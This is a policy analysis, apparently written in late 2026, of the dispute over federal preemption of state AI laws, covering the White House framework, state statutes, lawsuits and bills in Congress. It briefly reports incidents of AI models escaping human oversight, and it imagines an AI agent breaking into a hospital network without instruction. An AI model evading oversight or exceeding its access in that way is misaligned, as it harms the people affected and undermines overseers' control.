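Lofgren had a stronger argument about the money. The Constitution gives Congress the spending power, and in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court held that conditions on federal grants to states must be clear and related to the grant's purpose. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 to connect people to the internet, not to influence AI laws. Trump seems to have anticipated this problem, because in the order he told the Commerce Department to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects, and he limited the funding condition to what federal law allows. A state would have a plausible case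 if it lost money, but it would have little to sue over until the department withheld some.

The administration made a separate constitutional argument that some state AI laws improperly regulate interstate commerce. Obernolte's point relies on the same clause but concerns what Congress may do. The Supreme Court reads Congress's power under that clause very broadly, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) it let Congress ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own medical use. Congress could almost certainly preempt state laws on AI products that companies sell nationwide.

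The administration wanted judges to strike down state laws even though Congress had not acted. Bullock, the LawAI lawyer, expected this effort to fail against the best-known state AI laws, mainly because they do not favor in-state companies over out-of-state ones.

The Constitution does little to settle the boundary Obernolte asked about. States may regulate most AI products until Congress intervenes, and since Congress has the power to block almost all of that regulation, how much to block is a political choice.

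To preempt state AI laws, Congress has to regulate private parties rather than give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that forbade states to authorize sports betting because it gave states such an order. Congress could stop states from regulating AI development by, for instance, giving developers a federal right to build AI free of state rules. That right would be easy to draft, but it would also make it obvious if Congress had put no federal rules in place of the state ones.

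### From the January list to the March text

On March 20, the White House published its own version of which state laws should stay in force. It kept the three subjects in some form, added protection for some consumer laws, and proposed barring states from doing three things.

| Subject | Section 8(b) of the December order | Kratsios's answer to Obernolte | March recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
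| Children | Spare state laws on child safety | The same | Spare "generally applicable laws protecting children"; elsewhere, "particular laws to protect children" |
| Infrastructure | Spare state laws on computing and data centers, but allow general permitting reforms | Spare them; no exception mentioned | Spare zoning laws that determine where infrastructure goes |
| The state's own AI | Spare rules on procurement and use | The same | Spare them, including in law enforcement and public education |
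| Fraud and consumer protection | Not listed | Not mentioned | Spare laws of general applicability |
| Other topics | Left open | Not mentioned | No open category |
| AI development | Not listed | Not mentioned | States may not regulate it |
| Use of AI for things that are lawful without it | Not listed | Not mentioned | States may not "unduly burden" it |
| Unlawful acts by third parties | Not listed | Not mentioned | States may not penalize AI developers for them |

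In January, whether the framework would spare a state law depended on the law's subject. By March, it depended mostly on whether the state had written the law for AI. The White House wanted to preserve the states' "traditional police powers" (their general authority to protect health, safety and welfare) to enforce "laws of general applicability," which bind everyone alike. A fraud statute, for example, applies to a swindler who imitates a grandson's voice, whether or not he uses AI to do it.

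The new approach covers more subjects but probably protects fewer AI laws. States gained protection for laws on consumer protection and fraud, which were not on Kratsios's list. But the state laws that the administration and the industry complain about were mostly written specifically for AI, so they are not generally applicable. For example, a state law on children's use of chatbots was clearly safe in January, but its status was in doubt by March.

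The protection for infrastructure also became narrower. Zoning covers where a building may go, so a state could still keep data centers off farmland. A limit on a data center's water use is not a zoning law, but it might survive because the White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome "state AI laws" and a water rule may not be one. The White House's March document asks Congress to streamline only federal permitting. Kratsios had left out the exception for permitting reforms, and the White House did not use it in the document.

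The protection for a state's own use of AI changed least. California's rule that police must disclose AI-written reports would stay in force under either version. A state could also use its buying power to get some of what it could no longer require by law, for example by refusing to buy AI systems from companies that don't publish a safety plan.

Some of the March rules conflict. For example, a state might sue a chatbot's developer under a consumer protection law for failing to stop a swindler from using the chatbot to write fraudulent emails. The White House would leave that law in force because it is generally applicable, but it would also forbid states from penalizing a developer for someone else's crime. The recommendations do not specify which rule takes precedence.

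### Beyer's four examples

Beyer mentioned four states he thought were doing useful work: Colorado on hiring discrimination, California on transparency, New York on chatbots, and Florida on apps that make sexualized images. Kratsios did not say what would happen to any of these state efforts.

Colorado's 2024 act was the most at risk of being overridden. Nothing on the January list covers hiring, and Trump had singled the act out in the order. The March text doesn't protect it either, because the act applied only to AI systems. Colorado could still punish an employer under its ordinary discrimination law, but it would probably lose the duties specific to AI, such as the duty to assess a hiring system for bias. An employer who sorts résumés by hand needs no such assessment, so a company could argue that the duty unduly burdens the use of AI for a lawful activity. That argument is weaker against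 a plain ban on discriminatory results, since discrimination is also unlawful without AI.

California has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The best-known transparency law is SB 53, which the January list does not protect. Under the March text, Congress would almost certainly preempt it, because it applies to companies that train very large models and the White House would bar states from regulating AI development. California could argue that it regulates what developers publish, not how they build. But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which affects how they build. The argument would be stronger for AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data.

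New York is the hardest of the four cases. Beyer was probably referring to its law on AI companions, in force since November 2025. It requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The law covers users of all ages, so it was not clearly a child-safety law in the sense used in January. In March the White House promised to spare laws that protect consumers, but apparently only if they are generally applicable.

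New York also has a general ban on deceptive business practices, which would survive. The state could use it against a company whose chatbot claimed to be a person, but not to require a reminder every three hours. It is unclear whether the reminder requirement itself would survive. New York's better argument for keeping it is that a short notice is not an "undue" burden, so Congress would have no reason to preempt it.

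In the transcript, Beyer's Florida example is about apps that produce sexualized images "in mirrors," almost certainly a mishearing of "minors." A law against such apps fits the January protection for child safety. Under the March text, Florida could clearly prosecute someone who makes or shares the images, because the White House would preserve bans on child sexual abuse material "even where such material is generated by AI." The company behind the app has a better defense, because it could argue that a law against the app is specific to AI and that the user made the image. Florida could answer that offering the app is the company's own conduct. If the company built the app on somebody else's model, Florida could also argue that the White House's protection for AI developers doesn't apply because the company isn't one.

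Minnesota's nudification law, HF 1606, raises this problem. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the law forbids anyone who controls a website, app or piece of software to let users "nudify" pictures with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000. A company can be liable if a user manages to make such an image, even if the company neither knew about it nor intended it. The law protects adults as well as children, so the January list would have covered it only in part. Under the March text, a developer could object that Minnesota was punishing it for what its users did.

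Even that objection has an odd limit, because the White House would protect developers only from penalties for a third party's "unlawful" conduct. The developer would be covered if making the image was a crime, but would need another argument if the user could legally make it.

### A companion chatbot law for minors

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, is a good test of the two versions because only part of it is about children. It covers companion chatbots, which imitate human conversation and maintain a relationship with the user over time. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. For users of any age, the operator must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. People harmed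 by a violation can sue.

The January list would have left the rules for minors in force. The procedure for suicidal users was less certain to stay in force because it also protects adults. But section 8(b) covers laws "relating to" child safety, which is broad enough that the drafters could reasonably have left the whole statute in force.

In its March recommendations on children, the White House asked Congress to let states enforce "generally applicable laws protecting children, such as prohibitions on child sexual abuse material." In its recommendations on preemption that month, it described the protected laws as laws of general applicability, "including particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers."

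A company that wanted to escape SB 243 would argue that the "particular laws" are only examples of generally applicable laws, and that SB 243 doesn't qualify because California wrote it for one kind of AI product. California would respond that "particular laws to protect children" means laws written especially for children, and that the White House added the words so that such laws would survive.

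The company's reading fits the grammar better. It also fits the White House's example, because a ban on child sexual abuse material applies to photographs as well as AI images. But Trump had ordered the drafters not to propose preempting child-safety laws, and he had not limited this order to generally applicable ones. If the company is right, the White House recommended preempting some of the laws that he had told the drafters to spare.

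The other March rules do not settle whether states may keep SB 243. The law mostly governs how a company runs a chatbot rather than how it develops a model, although a company that had to retrain its model to block sexual images might call that development. The company also has no third party to blame when its own chatbot encourages a child to self-harm. Congress would have to say plainly whether states may keep laws like this one and whether those laws may be stricter than any federal duty to protect children.

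### What the order's enforcement measures had produced by December

While Congress considered the recommendations, the administration could still use the lawsuits and funding conditions set out in the order. In April 2026, the Justice Department began with Colorado, joining a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the state's 2024 act. Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, said that laws requiring AI companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

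The department objected in particular to the act's exemption for AI systems used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." It argued that the state was authorizing unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution requires, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains. This argument concerns equal protection, not interstate commerce.

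Colorado soon agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on a motion that xAI would file later, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that the state had repealed the original regulations by July. The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado, but through the legislature, which had begun to reconsider the act before Trump signed the order.

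The department was more cautious in Minnesota, where xAI sued in July over the nudification law. In August, the department filed a statement that Constantin described as backing the company. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but it argued that the law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The filing seems at odds with Sacks's assurance at the signing ceremony that the order would not target child-safety laws, although Minnesota's law also covers images of adults.

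On September 4, the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed, and on October 2 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the ban, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI had based its case on free speech, so the dispute did not test the administration's interstate commerce argument either.

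The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws was due on March 11. Axios still described it as overdue in late April, and the department does not appear to have published it by December. Other parts of the order depend on that list, including the broadband restriction and the Federal Communications Commission's 90-day deadline for opening a proceeding on a national disclosure standard. It is unclear whether any state had lost broadband money over an AI law by December. The threat could have discouraged some legislators even if the department never withheld any money.

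The Federal Trade Commission's policy statement was also due in March, and the agency published a proposed version on July 1. In it, the agency warned that AI companies may violate the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices if they train chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). The agency discussed Colorado's act as an example, although the state had already repealed it.

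This is the closest the administration came to explaining the phrase "truthful outputs," which Valerie Foushee had asked Kratsios about in January. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth." Even if finalized, the statement would only set out how the agency interprets the law, so to preempt a state statute, the administration would still have to convince a court that the statute conflicts with the federal ban on deception.

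State legislators were "increasingly" regulating AI six months after Trump warned them against it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). On December 1, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, released its annual review of state AI legislation. Jones's *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (2026) describes legislators' interest in regulating AI as bipartisan.

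## The March 2026 recommendations and their course through Congress

The White House published the framework on March 20 as four pages of recommendations to Congress. Its seven parts cover children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation, the workforce and the preemption of state laws. It contains no bill text, definition of AI, penalties, effective date or funding amounts, so legislators would still have had to write the law themselves.

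The White House said that Congress "should require" safety features in AI services that minors are likely to use, but only that it should "consider" a law on digital likenesses.

In March, the White House included copyright, government pressure on speech, workforce training and electricity costs, none of which Kratsios had presented as parts of the framework in January.

### Copyright and digital likenesses

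AI developers train their models on books, articles, pictures and music, often without the owners' permission. Their usual defense is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without a license. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original work.

The White House wrote that it believes training on copyrighted material is legal but accepts that "arguments to the contrary exist." It asked Congress not to influence how the courts settle the question. Developers can keep training in the meantime, so the delay mostly benefits them, although a company that loses in court could owe large damages.

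The White House also suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies for payment. A single novelist has little bargaining power against a company that uses millions of books, but thousands of novelists who agreed on a price might violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to fix prices. Congress could remove that risk with an exemption. The White House added that such a law should not address when a license is required, so a developer that expected to win on fair use could decline to negotiate.

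The White House recommended that Congress consider protecting people against the unauthorized distribution or commercial use of AI-generated replicas of their voice or appearance. Under such a law, a singer could stop a company from selling songs in a clone of her voice. The White House wanted exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting, and it warned that people might abuse the law to suppress speech. A politician might, for example, demand the removal of an embarrassing satirical video by calling it an unauthorized replica.

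### Government pressure on speech

Under the recommendations on censorship, Congress would bar the federal government from coercing AI companies to "ban, compel, or alter content" for partisan or ideological reasons, and would give Americans a way to seek redress if an agency tried to do so.

The First Amendment already forbids much of this. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But victims can find it hard to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Court dismissed their claims because they had not shown that the officials were likely to cause them further harm. A new right to redress might help people in that position, depending on how Congress wrote it.

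The administration itself could have faced challenges under such a law. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed its policy statement warning AI companies about training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses. A developer could call this federal pressure to alter content for ideological reasons, and the commission would presumably answer that it was only policing deception. The White House offered no test for distinguishing ideological pressure from policing deception.

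### Training for workers

When Kratsios talked about AI education in January, he focused mostly on children. The March recommendations also cover workers. Under them, Congress would use "non-regulatory methods" to add AI training to existing education and workforce programs, including apprenticeships. It would also help land-grant universities run demonstration projects and youth programs.

The White House also recommended more federal research on "task-level workforce realignment." A paralegal's job, for instance, includes searching documents, drafting letters and calling clients. AI might take over the searching and some of the drafting without eliminating the job, and ordinary employment statistics would miss the change. The research could help Congress choose policies later, but the White House proposed no new benefits for people who lose their jobs to AI in the meantime.

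### Who pays for data centers' electricity

At CES, Kratsios had treated his call for data-center companies to supply their own electricity as a policy separate from the legislation he was drafting.

A utility that builds a power plant or transmission line usually recovers the cost from its customers over many years. If it builds one for a data center that then closes or uses less power than expected, households may have to pay for equipment they never needed. Large new demand can also raise the price of power for everyone on the grid.

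In its March framework, the White House asked Congress to ensure that new AI data centers do not raise residential customers' electricity costs. It cited the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which technology companies had promised to pay for the power their data centers need. Five days after publication, Kratsios told Axios that Trump's AI push would not raise power bills.

The White House also wanted faster federal permits so that developers could generate power on site or "behind the meter," meaning on the customer's side of the utility's meter. This would spare other customers some of the cost of new power plants and lines, but many data centers would still want a backup grid connection, which someone would also have to pay for. The recommendation protects only residential customers, so small businesses' bills could still rise. Congress would also have to deal with the states, whose regulators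 set most retail electricity rates.

### The first drafts in Congress

No bill based on the framework had become law by early December 2026, and Congress had not preempted state AI laws in any other way.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, released a draft of her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act two days before the White House published its recommendations. Like the recommendations, the draft was meant to create a single federal rulebook, but it was much tougher on technology companies. It would have given AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and ended the protection that Section 230 gives online services. It also declared that training on copyrighted works without permission was not fair use, while the White House wanted Congress to leave that question alone.

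The most detailed attempt came from the House on June 4, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call (2026), the 269-page draft had four other sponsors, two from each party. Two of them, Scott Franklin and Suhas Subramanyam, had questioned Kratsios in January.

The draft would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI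 framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the sponsors relied heavily for oversight on existing federal programs that the bill would have put into law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that the bill also covered research, education, cybersecurity and international cooperation.

In March the White House had asked for a lasting ban on state regulation of AI development. Obernolte and Trahan offered a temporary ban and attached federal duties to it. If Congress passed nothing further within three years, the states would regain that power. But AI changes a lot in three years, and California could not have enforced a law like SB 53 in the meantime.

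In their Bloomberg Government essay *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan noted that Trump had just signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for review. They presented their bill as the clear national framework that should follow.

Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it too, Tech Times reported. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said the bill did nothing about algorithmic discrimination, AI companions or deepfakes. He added that Congress was taking away the states' tools and deferring to federal testing and oversight frameworks "that do not yet exist," according to Gizmodo.

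Branch was right that those subjects were missing, but it is less clear that states would have lost their power over them. A law that makes a chatbot remind users that it isn't human regulates how a company offers the product, and so does a ban on publishing deepfakes. Neither obviously targets the development of a model, though a company that had to retrain its model to comply might argue otherwise. The Tech Times headline about the bill freezing "state consumer protections" is broader than the bill's language.

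Some critics cared more about the frontier laws, where the states clearly stood to lose. One safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The LawAI lawyer Charlie Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far. But in Bullock (2026), *Congress Should Do Something*, he called it "net-negative as written" because its preemption was so sweeping. He wanted Congress to fix the bill rather than abandon it.

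### The White House's offer in June

Six days later the White House was negotiating a different bargain. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House was offering to support three online safety measures if Congress blocked state AI laws: the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act, and a federal age-verification requirement.

KOSA would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as sexual exploitation and eating disorders. The NO FAKES Act would give people rights over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, much as the White House had recommended in March. Blackburn was a leading sponsor of both bills. The offer looks designed to appeal to her and to other members who had voted against the 2025 moratorium because they feared for state child-safety laws.

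The White House was also prepared to accept KOSA's duty of care. In March it had told Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" and ambiguous standards about content, and KOSA's opponents had long said that the duty of care created both. Free speech groups objected to the June offer. They usually argue that a platform facing such a duty will remove lawful material to be safe, and that age checks make adults identify themselves before they can read or speak.

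A trade like this can lose votes as well as gain them. Some members want online safety laws but distrust preemption, and others want preemption but dislike new duties for platforms. To support the trade, each group had to accept the part it opposed. The offer had not led to preemption by December.

### The FRONTIER Act and the September bills

On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covered only the most advanced models. Trahan and Franklin were among its five original cosponsors. The bill would have required developers to publish model cards (documents describing a model and its test results), manage risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, with heavier duties for larger companies. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors wanted uniform national standards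 on these subjects to avoid differing state rules.

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It is much narrower than a general framework because it sets only one technical requirement.

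Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer but none had reached the House floor. One of the bills would have required developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act.

The House passed a bill on data centers' energy costs on September 16. It would require state utility regulators to consider a standard under which utilities charge data centers the full cost of the new power they need. This is close to what the White House asked for in March, although regulators could still reject the standard.

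Pressure for a broader law was growing by then. A coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cited several whistleblower accounts and summer incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight. Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

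Senators had several competing ideas. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a kill switch bill, and Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senators said none of these proposals was advancing, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

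The negotiators of the Senate draft that mattered most for preemption wanted federal law to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In January, Zoe Lofgren had objected to preempting state laws while Congress passed no federal law. The draft answered her objection better than the White House's recommendations had, because it would have given the federal government real authority over frontier models.

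AI companies were writing proposals too. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. If Congress set up a narrow procedure for blocking models, companies could argue that this procedure replaced the broader powers the government had been improvising with, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June.

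### Three bills that keep state laws

By December the leading House and Senate bills no longer overrode stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three of them and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. They differ in how the regulator would work:

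| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Main control over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer; Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat; Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |

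In March, the White House had asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body and to preempt burdensome state laws. All three bills go against both requests.

The FRONTIER Act changed the most. In July, Obernolte had presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but the revised version does not override stronger state laws. Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, but he was no longer formally a sponsor.

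Beyer had offered in January to help Kratsios write a federal framework. He and his two cosponsors published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and draft text on December 2. Jacobs described the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

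The draft would also address AI systems that improve themselves, a danger George Whitesides had raised at the hearing. The regulator could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what they put into developing them, and to keep humans meaningfully involved. Hashim and his coauthors concluded that the regulator could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. Kratsios had opposed regulating "hypothetical harms" when Whitesides asked him about self-improving AI.

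The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If a company's AI agent broke into a hospital's network without being told to, for example, the hospital could hold the developer responsible. The March recommendations would not have shielded the developer in that case, because the protection they propose covers unlawful conduct by a person who uses the model.

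Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The delay would give the government time to hire evaluators and write standards, but Hashim and colleagues considered it the bill's biggest problem because AI was advancing so fast.

### Why Congress had not agreed

The central disagreement is over whether federal law should be a floor, setting minimum duties that states can add to, or a ceiling that states cannot exceed. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

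Companies that complain about the patchwork gain little from a floor, since it adds a federal rule without removing any state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association was still arguing for one AI rulebook in late November, after technology companies had lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House also gave a reason for a ceiling other than cost, writing in March that AI development is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security, so a single state shouldn't set the terms for it.

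Opponents of a federal ceiling say it would replace existing state laws with federal ones that may be weaker. The September coalition letter urged senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." Its signers included Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, which conservatives are more likely to listen to than the other two. The signers asked for mandatory government standards, independent audits and a federal floor.

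Stronger federal rules could in principle persuade some of them to accept a ceiling. But Congress would have to agree on both the rules and preemption in the same bill, and the members who most want preemption tend to want the lightest federal rules. A federal standard could also become outdated while states had no power to add to it. A time limit like the one in the June draft reduces that risk without removing it.

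Senate rules make a compromise harder to avoid. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held only 53 seats in 2026, so they needed Democratic votes for any preemption bill. Nearly all Senate Republicans had also voted in 2025 to drop the moratorium.

### The elections and the White House's position

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills reach the floor.

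Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) predicted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but would not end the patchwork. Investors seem to have expected something similar, since a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares followed within days.

The new majority will still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) saw this as a chance for moderate legislation. He expected members of the new Congress to want heavy regulation and Trump to veto it, leaving room only for a lighter bill that dealt with the main concerns.

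Trump may accept more than Londono assumed, because the administration has changed its approach to frontier models since March. Bullock dated the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual hacking abilities. Before that, he wrote, officials had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and had mainly tried to preempt state safety laws. The voluntary testing order and the export restrictions followed in June. By December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

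Hashim and his coauthors thought that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would only formalize what the administration was already doing. The March recommendations, by contrast, would have given no agency the power to stop a release.

The administration is willing to control frontier models but has kept seeking preemption. It made its June offer to trade online safety laws for preemption eight days after Trump signed the testing order. Trump could therefore agree with Democrats on testing the most capable models and still refuse a bill that leaves every state AI law in place.
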